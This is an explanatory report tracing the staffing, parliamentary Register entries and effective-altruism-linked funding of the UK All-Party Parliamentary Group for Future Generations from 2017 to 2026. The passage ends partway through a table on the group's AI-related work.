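# Who ran and who paid for the UK All-Party Parliamentary Group for Future Generations

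## What the group is and how to read its entry in the Register

The All-Party Parliamentary Group for Future Generations is an informal group of British MPs and peers who want Parliament to take the long term seriously, including the risk of catastrophes that could end human civilisation or permanently cripple it. Students at Cambridge founded it in October 2017. It left Parliament's official list of such groups in March 2024 and returned in November 2025. People from outside Parliament have done its daily work, and for much of its history outside funders have paid them. Parliament keeps a public register that is meant to disclose who does this work and who pays for it.

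An all-party parliamentary group (APPG) brings together MPs and peers from several parties around one subject, such as a country, a policy question or a shared pastime. According to UK Parliament's *All-Party Parliamentary Groups*, these groups have no official status in Parliament, and many involve outsiders in their administration. Parliament gives them no budget, and MPs rarely have staff to spare for booking speakers, writing briefings, keeping the list of members and filing paperwork. Most APPGs therefore have a secretariat, usually a charity, a membership body or a consultancy, according to *What happened to all the APPGs?* (2024) by mySociety, a British charity that tracks Parliament's data. Brian and Hilton (2021), who were the group's own paid staff, write in *APPG for Future Generations Impact report* that APPGs have no formal funding, so charities or companies pay for many of the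 more active ones.

An APPG has none of a select committee's powers, though the two are easily confused. The House of Commons appoints select committees and gives them powers; the Committee on Standards, for instance, can order MPs to attend and to hand over documents. An APPG can only invite people. MPs alone sign off a select committee's report, but w4mp's *Guide to All Party Parliamentary Groups* warns MPs' staff that an outside sponsor may co-write an APPG's. The APPG for Future Generations used the vocabulary of a select committee in March 2020, when it opened an "inquiry" into long-term thinking in government, with "evidence sessions" and a former head of the civil service among the first witnesses.

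### Purpose, chairs and members

The group's stated purpose has barely moved. FDSD's *All parties for tomorrow* (2018) quotes it as raising awareness of long-term issues, finding ways to bring them into decision-making, and making room for cross-party talk about short-termism. APPG for Future Generations' *What We Do* has almost the same words. The dangers come in lower down: APPG for Future Generations' *Aims* lists "catastrophic and existential risks" after climate change and public health among the topics that short-termism pushes aside. (An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of permanent, drastic damage to humanity's future.)

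The people behind the group gave those risks more prominence. When CSER, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at the University of Cambridge, announced its support for the new group, it hoped for better discussion of "future generations, and hence existential risk". The secretariat's mission for 2020–21 likewise paired the rights of future generations with the effective handling of existential and catastrophic risks. All of these texts were public, but a reader who saw only the statement of purpose would underestimate how much these risks mattered to the group's staff.

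Its first chair was Daniel Zeichner, the Labour MP for Cambridge. Bambos Charalambous, also Labour, was vice chair, and the other two officers were the Conservative MP Cheryl Gillan and the astronomer Lord Rees, a crossbench (non-party) peer and a co-founder of CSER. The rules then required at least four officers, including two MPs, one person from the governing party and one from the main opposition, so the group had the minimum number. By March 2020 Charalambous was chair, with Lord Bird, the founder of *The Big Issue*, as co-chair; he signed himself as chair in PoliticsHome's *We must look to the long-term*. A peer can co-chair an APPG, but its "Chair and Registered Contact", who is responsible for its compliance with the rules, must be an MP. The vice-chairs of 2020–21 included Simon Fell (Conservative), Philippa Whitford (Scottish National Party) and Wera Hobhouse (Liberal Democrat).

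Membership grew quickly and then slowly. Brian and Hilton give 23 members in March 2019, 80 on 1 June 2020 and 108 at the end of June 2021. They break down the last figure as 38 Labour, 29 Conservative, 19 crossbench, six each for the SNP and the Liberal Democrats, three Green, two Democratic Unionist, one Plaid Cymru, two non-affiliated and one bishop, which adds up to 107 rather than 108. Conservatives made up a little over a quarter of the list while the party held a large majority in the Commons. The median event drew 13 parliamentarians, and the staff counted seven MPs as highly engaged, so the membership total is a poor guide to how many members were active.

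The Register names only officers, so none of these membership figures comes from it. An APPG must publish its full list of members on its website, or supply it on request if it has no website, as an official answer of October 2024 in StreetGuide's *All-party Parliamentary Groups* (2024) confirms.

### The entry, field by field

Parliament publishes a new edition of the *Register of All-Party Parliamentary Groups* (the Register) about every six weeks and keeps older editions online with the latest. The Parliamentary Commissioner for Standards' *Guide to the Rules on All-Party Parliamentary Groups* (2015), lightly revised in 2017, set out the fields an entry had to contain during the group's first years. Entries today still have most of those fields.

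An entry opens with the group's title, its purpose in no more than fifty words, and its category. UK Parliament's *Register Of All-Party Parliamentary Groups* (2024) gives the Energy Security APPG's purpose as "To promote the security of energy supply in the UK" and its category as "Subject Group". Each APPG supplies these words itself. The entry then lists the officers, with their roles, names and parties, and the chair's contact details.

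The entry may list a public enquiry point below the chair. This person need not be in Parliament and is often the best clue to who does the work. In June 2026 the APPG on Conflict Prevention, Conflict Resolution and Peacebuilding kept Miranda Hurst as its enquiry point but changed her listed organisation from Mercy Corps to Search for Common Ground. If an outside organisation provides a secretariat of registrable value, the secretariat has its own line, with a web address. Another block shows the date of the last annual general meeting (AGM), whether the APPG has published its accounts, and the next reporting deadline.

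The last part of the entry lists benefits, which matter most for this report. An APPG must register what it receives from any source outside Parliament once the total from that source passes £1,500 in a calendar year. The entry gives the exact sum for financial benefits (money) but only a £1,500 band, such as £1,501–3,000 or £3,001–4,500, for benefits in kind (goods or services). The value given for a secretariat should reflect the full cost of employing its staff for the hours they work, including pensions and office space. An APPG does not register volunteers' time, and it must not register anything it buys with its own funds.

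If a donor pays somebody else to act as secretariat, the APPG must explain this in the benefits section and name whoever ultimately funded the benefit. Policy Connect's *Registering the Result of an AGM* includes a form from February 2026 in which the All-Party Parliamentary Health Group valued its secretariat for the coming year at £100,501–102,000. The group named twelve bodies that fund Policy Connect, a think tank, to provide it, including Becton Dickinson, a medical technology company, and the University of Oxford. The form shows who pays and roughly how much in total, but not how much each body pays.

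The 2015 guide also required a charity acting as secretariat to reveal, within 28 days of a request, which commercial organisations had given it more than £5,000 over the past year. Foundations and grant funds are not obviously commercial organisations, so the rule about naming the ultimate payer was the useful one for a group that, by its own staff's account, relied on charitable grants.

Every APPG had to meet at least twice a year, including an AGM. The AGM required about a week's notice and five members present, at least one of them an MP. Members elected officers there and, if the APPG had received more than £12,500 in money or in kind during its reporting year, approved an income and expenditure statement for publication. The statement covers all income, however small, but an APPG may leave its donors anonymous in it. The Register does name donors, but only those who gave more than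 £1,500.

### What changed in 2024

The Committee on Standards' *All-Party Parliamentary Groups* (2023) called APPGs a valuable part of Parliament's work, but repeated the committee's earlier fear that they could become "the next great parliamentary scandal", with commercial interests in effect buying access. The committee had considered barring outside secretariats but found little support for the idea in either House. It proposed light rules for APPGs without outside benefits and heavier ones for the rest.

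| | 2015 guide | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| Officers | At least four | Exactly four |
| APPGs in which one MP may be an officer | No limit | Six |
| Members | No minimum | Twenty |
| Income and expenditure statement | Above £12,500 a year | Every APPG, even for a nil return |
| Quorum at the AGM | Five | Five, or eight with more than £1,500 in outside benefits |
| Secretariat from a foreign government | No ban | Banned, whether supplied or funded |

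An APPG that receives more than £1,500 a year in outside benefits must also publish an annual report and have its AGM chaired by a member from outside the group, drawn from a pool that the Speaker appoints. All four officers become jointly liable for following the additional rules. Even a modest paid secretariat costs more than £1,500, so in practice these rules apply to any APPG with staff.

Parallel Parliament's *All-party Parliamentary Groups* (2023) records that the Commons approved a motion on 19 July 2023 to bring in the changes from 16 October. For existing APPGs, the relevant date was 31 March 2024, when the rules took effect according to both mySociety and PoliticsHome's *Charities Suffer From APPG Rule Changes* (2024). On 6 March, the Energy Security APPG still had six officers, two more than the new rules would allow.

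### How an entry can mislead

Each edition of the Register shows entries as they stood on its date, and a search engine may well lead to an old edition. mySociety's *APPG Register Changes* (2026) compares the editions of 18 May and 29 June 2026 and finds 21 APPGs added, 12 removed and 105 altered. For example, the Data Centres APPG's entry in May described its benefit in kind only as "Secretariat", worth £24,001–25,500. By the end of June, the entry listed Google and ARK Data Centres as paying iNHouse Communications to act as secretariat, and the value had risen to £39,001–40,500, for a period that had begun in January. Zeichner and Charalambous are listed as officers in earlier entries for the Future Generations group, but only the newest edition is a safe source for who holds office now.

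Older editions are worth reading too, because benefits disappear from later ones. On 1 December 2025 the Access to Justice APPG's entry still listed a secretariat worth £28,501–30,000, which the Legal Aid Practitioners Group had provided until that September with money from the Legal Education Foundation. mySociety's *APPG Register Changes* (2026) shows that the edition of 12 January 2026 listed no benefits for the group. Under the 2015 guide, a benefit was supposed to stay listed for at least twelve months after it ended, but this one was gone in little more than four. The only reliable way to trace a group's funding is therefore to read the editions in sequence.

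The Register gives two dates for each benefit: when the APPG received it and when the APPG registered it. These should be no more than 28 days apart, but the gap is often longer. The All-Party Parliamentary Engineering Group received £5,000 each from Laing O'Rourke and Sizewell C on 3 April 2025 and registered both on 1 October, according to mySociety's *APPG Register Changes* (2025). The Register was therefore missing £10,000 that summer. The date of receipt also may not show what period the money covers. For example, the All-Party Parliamentary Human Rights Group registered a two-year grant of £70,000 from the Barrow Cadbury Trust under a single day in June 2023.

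The Register records support for an APPG's staffing differently depending on whether it comes in kind or as money. If a university or a charity lends an APPG its staff, the entry lists a benefit in kind labelled "Secretariat", with a value band and a start and end date. If a funder gives the APPG money to hire its own staff, the entry lists the donor, the sum and two dates, but not the salaries, because an APPG must not register what it buys for itself. The entry for the Access to Medicines and Medical Devices APPG changed from the first form to the second in the winter of 2025–26. It had listed a secretariat from the consultancy RPP Group at £60,001–61,500; it then listed £15,000 from each of two drug companies, Regeneron and AbbVie, with no description. The entry does not show whether that money pays for a secretariat.

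An empty benefits section is even weaker evidence. According to a case published by UK Parliament, the APPG for Boxing left its secretariat's services off the form it submitted in August 2021, and the Parliamentary Commissioner for Standards found the entry inaccurate only after someone complained about a related matter. But an empty section can also be correct. Students and volunteers ran the APPG for Future Generations until March 2019, and the rules did not require it to register their time.

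## Who supplied the secretariat, from 2017 to 2026

Cambridge students ran the group for its first year and a half. From March 2019 its paid staff were Sam Hilton, Caroline Baylon and, for about two years, Natasha Brian. Baylon was working alone when the secretariat stopped in early 2024, and she has run the group again since its return in November 2025. Most of these dates, and nearly all the figures for working time, come from Hilton. He set them out on the Effective Altruism Forum under a username, as weeatquince (2025), in *APPG for Future Generations past impact review and personal retrospective*. (Effective altruism is a movement that tries to find, by evidence and reasoning, where money and work do the most good.)

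| Period | Who did the work (1.0 = full time) | Total |
|---|---|---|
| October 2017 – February 2019 | Students and volunteers, with CSER as host for the first year | No figure |
| March 2019 – spring 2020 | Hilton 0.8, Baylon 0.2 | 1.0 |
| Spring 2020 – January 2021 | Brian 1.0, Hilton 0.8, Baylon 0.2 | 2.0 |
| February 2021 – March 2022 | Brian 1.0, Hilton 0.2, Baylon 0.2 | 1.4 |
| April – October 2022 | Baylon 0.2, Hilton 0.1 | 0.3 |
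| November 2022 – January 2024 | Baylon 1.0 | 1.0 |
| February 2024 – October 2025 | Nobody | 0 |
| From November 2025 | Baylon | No figure |

### The students and CSER

The group grew out of a research project by Natalie Jones, Mark O'Brien and Thomas Ryan of the Cambridge Future of Sentience Society, which CSER had helped to set up the year before. They compared how different countries represent future generations in politics. According to CSER, they chose an APPG for Britain because it would have direct access to political decision-making and remain independent of the government. Their paper made seven recommendations, and FDSD reports that an APPG came first, as a good place to start. A select committee of both Houses was a more distant goal.

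Hilton (2021), in *A little bit of funding goes a long way*, names two students, Jones and Tildy Stokes, as the founders. CSER listed them as coordinators when it announced the group. By the launch in Parliament on 22 January 2018, they had signed up eighteen MPs and peers, including the chair.

Accounts differ on how much of this was CSER's doing. In its first announcement, CSER promised to "provide the Secretariat for this group in the coming years". By the launch, it said that students ran the secretariat and CSER hosted it. University of Cambridge's *Existential Risk*, a case study for the 2021 national assessment of university research, gives CSER the most credit. It says that CSER researchers "created that APPG" together with MPs and peers, and that CSER hosted the secretariat "in its first year". Universities write such case studies to show that their research has had effects outside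 academia, and assessors grade them, so Cambridge had a reason to emphasise the role of CSER's researchers.

But the students and the research centre were never fully separate. Jones was both a PhD student and a CSER research affiliate, CSER researchers supervised the paper, and CSER employed her from October 2019. A photograph of the founding "team" shows the students with Lord Rees and two CSER researchers, Simon Beard and Julius Weitzdörfer. The students probably did the daily work while CSER gave them a base, supervision and speakers. It is unclear what "hosting" meant in practice. This matters for the Register because volunteers' time was exempt but office space was not, so CSER's help may have been worth enough to declare.

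CSER kept close ties with the group after it stopped being the host. Its researcher Haydn Belfield acted as liaison with the group from 2019, and both Hilton and Baylon became CSER research affiliates. But CSER can fairly be described as providing the secretariat for the first year or so at most.

### Hilton, Baylon and Brian

In late 2018 the outgoing secretariat chose Hilton and Baylon to run the group together. Hilton had spent five years as a policy adviser in the civil service. CSER's *Sam Hilton* records that he led the team responsible for civil nuclear safety policy and worked on financial stability at the Treasury. He had also founded and run Effective Altruism London, served as assistant director of The Life You Can Save, a charity that promotes effective giving, and helped run The High Impact Network. Writing as weeatquince (2020) in *APPG on Future Generations impact report*,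 he said that it was his first year on a parliamentary project of this kind.

Baylon's background was in security research and foresight, the systematic study of possible futures. She had led the work on cyber security at Chatham House, the London foreign-policy institute, and had researched the spread of cyber weapons for the Foreign Office. She already had a full-time job elsewhere when she joined the group. CSER's *Caroline Baylon* says that while working for the group she was also research lead at the insurer AXA, in an internal think tank on cyber security, AI and technology.

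Brian and Hilton write that "a full time secretariat" ran the group from March 2019. By Hilton's later figures, this was one full-time post split between two people, with Hilton working four days a week and Baylon, who had another job, working one. The secretariat grew to the equivalent of two full-time posts when Brian joined in a junior full-time role, in April 2020 by one account and May by the other.

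Brian and Hilton reported an average of 1.72 full-time staff for the thirteen months from June 2020 to June 2021. Hilton's retrospective gives 2.0 before he cut his hours and 1.4 afterwards, which also averages 1.72 over those months if the cut came at the end of December 2020, as the earlier report says. Because Hilton contributed to both documents, the match is evidence only of consistent record-keeping.

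The staff also estimated, roughly and after the fact, how they had spent those thirteen months:

| Work | Share of staff time |
|---|---|
| Campaigns | 35% |
| Research | 25% |
| Running events and recruiting members | 20% |
| Administration, volunteers and networking | 20% |

The secretariat did more than book rooms and circulate minutes. It spent a quarter of its time on a single campaign, for Lord Bird's Wellbeing of Future Generations Bill, which was more than it spent on events and recruitment combined. Brian and Hilton nevertheless maintain that it is not a lobby group, because it gives non-partisan support to any parliamentarian who cares about the future and has its effects only through them.

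The secretariat's staff sometimes worked in other capacities. Hilton and Baylon researched a paper on British risk management as CSER affiliates, and the group launched it for parliamentarians in February 2021. A paper by Hilton and Sahil Shah, a food-security researcher, followed four months later. APPG for Future Generations' *Our research* describes Hilton as a CSER affiliate "who also provides the Secretariat". Staff also gave evidence to select committees in a personal capacity. The name on a document therefore does not reliably show whether the group, CSER or an individual was responsible for it.

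Money was short by January 2021. Hilton had failed to raise enough to expand, and when another job came up in February he cut his time to one day a week, mainly to manage Brian. He does not name the job, though his CSER profile lists him as director of research at Charity Entrepreneurship, which helps people start charities. Brian was then the only full-time member of staff until she resigned in March 2022.

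For the next seven months the secretariat did about a day and a half of work a week. Baylon had agreed to take over but did not finish at her other job until towards the end of the year. Hilton lists November, with a question mark, as the month she began full time. Under her the group turned towards her own fields, including defence and Ukraine. Hilton is inconsistent about his own part in this period. In his introduction he says he worked one day a week, mostly from 2021 to 2023, but in his dated list he records half a day a week from April 2022 and nothing after October.

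### The Centre for Policy Foresight

The *About the Secretariat* page on the group's website names a different provider, the Centre for Policy Foresight, a think tank on global catastrophic risks and long-term thinking in policymaking. The page lists only its co-directors, Hilton and Baylon. Baylon's biography describes her job at AXA as a past one, so the current version of the page probably dates from late 2022 or later. Hilton has since left, so the page is out of date.

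It is unclear whether the Centre is a registered company or charity. The group's page gives neither a company number nor a charity number. Hilton's retrospective covers the staffing from 2019 to 2025 but does not mention the Centre, and it directs potential funders to Baylon herself. Giving What We Can's *APPG Future Generations*, a page on a donation platform linked to effective altruism, calls the recipient the "Secretariat to the APPG". On this evidence, the Centre could be a name that two people used for their joint work or a small organisation with its own legal existence. The next step is to search for the name at Companies House and the Charity Commission, though finding nothing would not quite settle the question, since a small unincorporated association can lawfully be absent from both.

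None of these descriptions comes from the Register. The relevant editions, from March 2019 to March 2024, may name the Centre, CSER or an individual, because an APPG's secretariat need not be an organisation. In the winter of 2025–26, for example, mySociety recorded that the Africa APPG had replaced the Royal African Society with an individual, Rita Davids, as its secretariat. That APPG's benefits section became empty in the same edition. A reader looking only for an institution's name would miss any similar entry for the Future Generations group.

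### The removal in 2024 and the return in 2025

In early 2024 Baylon flew to the United States to care for relatives after a family emergency. She was the only member of staff, and her funding was not steady enough to pay for cover. Hilton writes that without a secretariat the group "ceased to exist", and he dates its removal from the Register to March 2024.

The group's calendar makes his explanation plausible. In 2021 the staff gave themselves until 28 February to complete the meetings, AGM and paperwork needed "to stay listed", and they held the AGM that month. If the annual deadline still fell at the end of February in 2024, it came within weeks of Baylon's departure, when nobody was there to organise an AGM.

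Hilton does not mention the new rules for APPGs, which took effect at the end of the same month. The timing suggests they may have contributed. The new minimum membership is unlikely to have been a problem, since the group had been far above it in 2021. The heavier paperwork is a likelier obstacle, because the group had no secretariat left to do it. The rules may therefore have made a rescue harder, but the loss of the only member of staff is enough to explain the removal. Comparing the edition of 6 March 2024 with the next one would check Hilton's date but not the cause, because entries have no field for why an APPG left.

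The general election of July 2024 came too late to have caused the removal. But it meant that even if Baylon had kept the group going through the spring, she would have had to register it again. The official form, as completed by the All-Party Parliamentary Health Group (*Registration Form for All-Party Parliamentary Groups*, 2024), requires every APPG, including those that existed in the previous parliament, to hold an inaugural meeting in the new parliament, elect officers and apply within 28 days.

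Under Parliament's current rules, a cross-party group may operate without registering, but it may not use "All-Party" or "parliamentary" in its name or display Parliament's crowned portcullis. It also has lower priority for meeting rooms. An MP who chairs such a group declares its benefits in their own entry in the separate register of members' interests. There was probably little to declare in this case, since Hilton lists no secretariat or achievements between January 2024 and October 2025.

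Baylon began to rebuild the group in mid-2025. Hilton reports that it registered again and resumed events that November, with new officers, whom he does not name. In December it held a joint event with a cross-party foresight group in the Ukrainian parliament. Hilton's November date can be checked against the Register. mySociety counts 26 APPGs that joined between 9 September and 1 December 2025, and another 12 that joined by 12 January 2026. If Hilton is right, the group should be among the 26, or among the 12 if it filed its form late, but the totals alone do not confirm this.

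According to the latest evidence, Hilton's account of December 2025, Baylon now runs the group. Saïd Business School's undated profile, *Caroline Baylon*, also describes her as running it. Hilton has left the project entirely. He writes that he expects no further difficulties, although the group again depends on one person, and he was still inviting readers to fund Baylon's work.

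## Who paid, and how to trace each grant

Two grant-makers linked to effective altruism supplied most of the group's traceable money. Between June 2020 and April 2022, the group registered five payments totalling £222,394. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which recommends grants for work on humanity's long-term survival, accounts for £170,651 (77%). The rest came from the Long-Term Future Fund, a grant fund within Effective Altruism Funds.

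| Date in the Register | Donor | Amount | Rough value in dollars that day | Edition to check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 June 2020 | Long-Term Future Fund | £51,743 | $65,000 | 21 April 2021 |
| 24 August 2020 | Survival and Flourishing Fund | £15,926 | $21,000 | 14 July 2021 |
| 26 October 2021 | Survival and Flourishing Fund | £28,707 | $40,000 | 19 October 2022 |
| 18 February 2022 | Survival and Flourishing Fund | £61,367 | $83,000 | 30 November 2022 |
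| 11 April 2022 | Survival and Flourishing Fund | £64,651 | $84,000 | 30 November 2022 |

All five lines list financial benefits without a description, so they don't show that the money paid for staff. The first donor appears as "Center for Effective Altruism Long Term Future Fund" because the Centre for Effective Altruism, a charity then based in Oxford, ran Effective Altruism Funds at the time. A search for "Effective Altruism Funds" would miss it.

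### What the dates mean

The figures above come from a database copy of the Register. The Register gives a date of receipt and a date of registration for each benefit, but the copy keeps only one, almost certainly the date of registration. For a secretariat, the date of receipt is normally the first day of service. The copy dates the Foreign Affairs APPG's secretariat to 6 September 2022, three days before the service was due to begin, and the Future of Work APPG's to February 2022, more than three months after it had begun, so neither can be a date of receipt. Entries for money have no period of service to compare, but their dates are in the same column.

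If the group kept to the 28-day limit, each payment reached it within four weeks of the date in the table. But APPGs often register payments late, so the original editions are a better source for dates of receipt when reconstructing the group's cash flow.

For about two months in 2021, the group's entry in the Register probably showed no benefits, although the group had a full-time employee and two part-time ones. The Long-Term Future Fund's payment had dropped out of the Register by June and the first payment from the Survival and Flourishing Fund by late August. The next payment did not appear until the end of October.

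### Money before 2020 and after 2022

The database copy draws on editions of the register from January 2021 to November 2022. Benefits usually drop off the register after about a year, so the copy could not include anything the group registered before 2020. The group certainly had earlier funding. The first impact report by the APPG for Future Generations, on the fifteen months to May 2020, lists four funders: the Long-Term Future Fund, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, the Centre for Effective Altruism and the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, an American charity that supports research on existential risk.

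Hilton, writing as weeatquince, recalls that he and Baylon had about £30,000 to start with in 2019. The known grant rounds of the two larger funders came at the end of that year, so the starting money probably came from the Centre for Effective Altruism and the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, though neither report gives the amounts. Any gift above £1,500 should be in the 2019 and 2020 editions of UK Parliament's register of all-party groups. The group was already on the contents page of the July 2018 edition, so readers can check every edition from then on, including for any sign of the help that CSER gave in the student years.

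The APPG for Future Generations lists Lord Rees's work as sponsoring peer and the time of CSER's Haydn Belfield as gifts in kind, but gives no value for either. Belfield's time might have been worth enough to register, unlike a peer's own work.

The editions from January 2023 to March 2024 cover most of the period when Baylon worked full time. They are the most likely to list a donor missing from the table.

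### Matching the Register to the funders' lists

Funders announce grants in dollars, often months before the British recipient registers them in pounds. The EA Forum Wiki's user-maintained page *All-Party Parliamentary Group for Future Generations* lists totals up to June 2022 of over $60,000 from Effective Altruism Funds and over $250,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund. For these totals, it cites the announcements of the Long-Term Future Fund's November 2019 grants and of two Survival and Flourishing Fund rounds, SFF-2019-Q4 and SFF-2021-H1.

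The Long-Term Future Fund's grant is easier to match. The wiki cites only one grant from the fund, and the £51,743 that the group registered was worth about $65,000 at the time. The seven months between announcement and registration are long but not implausible, since the group was still changing from a volunteer project into an employer. It is fairly safe to infer that the announced grant and the registered one are the same.

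The Survival and Flourishing Fund's grants are harder to trace. An earlier version of the wiki page put the fund's total at over $170,000 and cited only SFF-2021-H1. An editor later added SFF-2019-Q4 and raised the total to over $250,000, which implies roughly $170,000 from the 2021 round and $80,000 from the 2019 one. The payments of February and April 2022 differ by more than £3,000 but were worth almost the same in dollars, about $83,000 and $84,000. They look like two equal instalments of a single dollar grant, and their sum is close to the $170,000 from the 2021 round. A bank's conversion charges could explain the small shortfall.

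The other two payments don't match the wiki as well. The August 2020 payment presumably belongs to the 2019 round, but it was worth only about $21,000, a quarter of what the wiki implies. The October 2021 payment, worth about $40,000, doesn't clearly belong to either round. All four payments total about $228,000, so at least $22,000 of the wiki's total is missing from the table. It may be missing because some of the money never went to the group. Brian and Hilton write that additional funding from the Survival and Flourishing Fund paid for research that Hilton and Baylon did as affiliates of CSER. If that money went through the university, the group had no reason to register it.

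The fund's published lists could settle much of this, because they name the charity that receives each grant as well as the project it supports. The recipient matters because an APPG is not itself a charity. The APPG for Future Generations reports that becoming an employer involved registering a company and opening a bank account, but does not name the company. That company may have received some of the grants directly, or a charity may have received them on the group's behalf. The Register names the donor of a financial benefit but not the account that received the money.

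### How the two funds choose, and whose money it is

The Long-Term Future Fund pools donations, and a small committee of fund managers decides which applications to support. The fund published written explanations with its grants in 2019, so readers can look for its reasons in the November 2019 announcement.

At the Survival and Flourishing Fund, several recommenders study the applications separately, and each estimates how much good each additional sum of money would do at each organisation. Software then simulates the recommenders taking turns to spend a budget according to their own estimates, and the funder decides what to do with the result. An applicant can therefore do well if only one or two recommenders are enthusiastic, which may suit a small and unusual project such as a parliamentary group. The fund publishes recipients and amounts but seldom its recommenders' reasons, so readers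 can use its lists to check that it backed the group, but usually not to learn why.

Most of the money behind those recommendations comes from Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who helped build Skype. Tallinn co-founded CSER with Lord Rees and the philosopher Huw Price. He invested early in DeepMind, the AI company that Google bought in 2014, and in May 2021 he led a $124 million funding round for Anthropic, another AI company. The group registered £154,725 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund in the year after that round. Its entry names only the fund, so a reader would need to know who finances the fund to connect the group with Tallinn or his stakes in AI companies.

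The group was cheap to run. Brian and Hilton quote an outside assessment by a member of the effective altruism community, who put its 2020 spending at roughly $40,000 for one full-time employee, called this "very inexpensive" and thought the staff could be paid better. In their own pitch to donors, Brian and Hilton claimed about one major policy success for every £35,000. That figure is just over £100,000 of spending across the two reports divided by three successes, and it depends heavily on how much credit the group deserves for each.

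### Founders Pledge and Giving What We Can

Founders Pledge, a charity whose members promise to give away part of what they earn from selling their companies, also recommended the group. Its *All-Party Parliamentary Group for Future Generations* gives more reasons for supporting the group than either larger funder's entry in the Register could. Founders Pledge credits the group with supporting Lord Rees's successful call for a House of Lords committee on risk, producing a paper that preceded a government promise to review its risk assessments, and helping to prompt a commitment in Scotland to consider the long term. It also argues that few others in politics were paying attention to future generations, so extra money would add something new.

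The evidence for two of those successes has weakened since. In 2021 the staff claimed to have done 85% of the useful work by outside organisations towards the promise to review risk assessments, and 95% of that towards the Scottish commitment. In December 2025 weeatquince cut these shares to 50% and 45%, because other organisations had carried on the work. He also lowered the Scottish commitment's impact from medium to low, since a new commissioner for future generations now seemed somewhat unlikely. Both sets of figures are one insider's estimates, but the later ones draw on four more years of evidence.

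Founders Pledge also funded the group, though perhaps before recommending it. Its *High-Impact Grantees Funded by Our Community* lists the group among organisations that Founders Pledge has vetted and funded, but gives no amount. None of the five registered payments names Founders Pledge. Its page about the group mentions joint work on Ukraine that appeared in June 2023 and refers to the 2024 general election as upcoming, so the current version of the recommendation was written between those dates. If the money also came then, and exceeded £1,500, it should be in the editions of the register between mid-2023 and the group's removal in March 2024. Smaller gifts, or gifts passed on under another name, would be harder to find.

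Giving What We Can, which runs a donation platform, recommended the group based on Founders Pledge's evaluation. It dropped the recommendation because it decided to rely only on evaluators it had investigated, not because of any finding against the group. Its page on the group still invites donations.

Those donations may not have reached Baylon. weeatquince writes that, as he understands it, Giving What We Can redirected money for the group to its own Risks and Resilience Fund, partly because the group had stopped existing for a while. He doesn't say how much. A donor who gave through the page would need to ask Giving What We Can where the money went, because money that never reached the group would not appear in the Register.

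### What the group cost, and whether the sums agree

The APPG for Future Generations spent about £38,000 in the fifteen months to May 2020, almost all of it on pay. Hilton received £29,250 and Baylon £7,300, and about £1,500 went on travel, events and similar costs. The report puts the true cost at about £80,000, including the extra income Hilton and Baylon gave up by not working elsewhere.

Brian and Hilton put the cost of the next thirteen months, from June 2020 to June 2021, at about £63,500. Hilton's salary was £35,000 a year pro rata and Brian's was £32,000. Baylon received £10,700 for the period, and office and communication costs were about £3,100.

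The group registered £67,669 in June and August 2020, at the start of this period, and nothing more until after it ended. Registered income therefore exceeds reported costs by £4,169, or less than 7%. This is good evidence that the two grants were large enough to fund the secretariat for the year. We would also expect the totals to be this close if the Register and the staff's report describe the same money.

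But it is not an audit, and the costs do not quite add up. Thirteen months of Brian's salary comes to about £34,700. Hilton's four days a week until December come to £16,300, and his later work, at half a day to a day a week, adds between £1,750 and £3,500. With Baylon's pay and the office costs, the total is between £66,500 and £68,300, which is £3,000 to £4,800 more than the report gives. Counting only twelve months for Brian lowers the bottom of the range to £63,900, so the staff may have used her annual salary by mistake. The corrected range happens to include £67,669, which makes the match look better than the evidence warrants.

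The separate research is a bigger problem. Brian and Hilton count the risk management paper as 12.5% of staff time, which would be worth roughly £7,500 in pay, but they also say that additional money from the Survival and Flourishing Fund paid for it. It is unclear whether the £63,500 includes that pay and whether the £15,926 registered in August 2020 includes that grant. If only one of the two figures includes the money for the paper, the close match is partly a coincidence.

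Some of the Long-Term Future Fund's £51,743 may also have covered spring 2020, when Brian started work. The payment appears in the Register on the first day of the new period, but the previous impact report already lists the fund among the group's backers. The Register omits small donations and any balance carried over from the year before.

An income and expenditure statement would be a better source, and one ought to exist because the group's income was large enough that it had to publish one. Brian and Hilton list filing accounts and reporting to funders among the tasks they had completed. The statement for the year that included summer 2020 would show how much money the group had at the start and end of that year, which neither the Register nor an impact report can show.

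### The shortages of 2021 and 2024

The group registered no money for fourteen months after August 2020. In January 2021 Hilton sought money to expand, mostly for more policy research, but did not get it. Brian and Hilton give the shortage of funds as a key reason for the cut in Hilton's hours. Yet their report also lists the target of raising money for extending contracts or hiring by September 2021 as achieved. Funders were apparently willing to keep paying for the existing secretariat but not for the larger research programme Hilton wanted.

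In his retrospective, Hilton, writing as weeatquince, asks whether he should have kept going, even unpaid, when money for policy work was hard to find. He thinks his move probably did more good, but that carrying on might have been the right choice given what he knew then. He also criticises how effective altruism organisations report on policy work. Many count meetings held or newspaper mentions as impact, and he wants funders to demand better. A grant-maker might hesitate to fund policy work partly because it is hard to tell from such reports alone whether a group's work is useful.

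The largest payments arrived after Hilton had stepped back. The group registered £126,018 in February and April 2022, before and after Brian resigned in March. If staff pay stayed at its earlier rates, and all the registered money was for running costs, the group would have had about £120,000 that April, when its paid staff time was about to fall to a day and a half a week. Baylon's full-time pay from late 2022, events and the work on Ukraine could account for much of that money by January 2024, though neither Hilton nor the Register gives Baylon's pay.

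The 2024 shortage therefore differed from the earlier one. weeatquince describes the problem as unsteady funding, not an empty account. A group with one employee and irregular grants can have enough money for this year's salary and still be unable to hire anyone else.

No funder has come to light since the group returned in November 2025, and a month later Hilton was still looking for people to fund Baylon. mySociety's comparisons of successive editions of the Register, up to 29 June 2026, show no change to the group's entry after it rejoined, which suggests that it registered no new benefits in its first months back. This is weaker evidence, because the original entry may have included a benefit and late registration is common.

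That original entry may also show money left over from before 2024. For example, mySociety records that the Golf APPG registered £25,000 from "APPG for Golf in the previous Parliament". If the old Future Generations group passed a balance to the new one, the new group's entry could likewise list the old group as the donor without naming the original funders.

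## What the group did about AI, and whether funders steered it

The group did little on AI, although its main funders cared a lot about existential risk. Its public record contains one meeting devoted to AI, held in July 2018, when students still ran the group and two years before the large grants. The paid staff who took over in 2019 worked mainly on how the government prepares for disasters of all kinds and on a bill to protect future generations.

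| Subject | Work | Date |
|---|---|---|
| AI itself | Meeting on how to make AI safe | July 2018 |
| | Plan to study language models, AI cyber security and autonomous weapons | About 2023–24, apparently not carried out |
| Extreme risks that include AI | Meeting on drone swarms | June 2019 |
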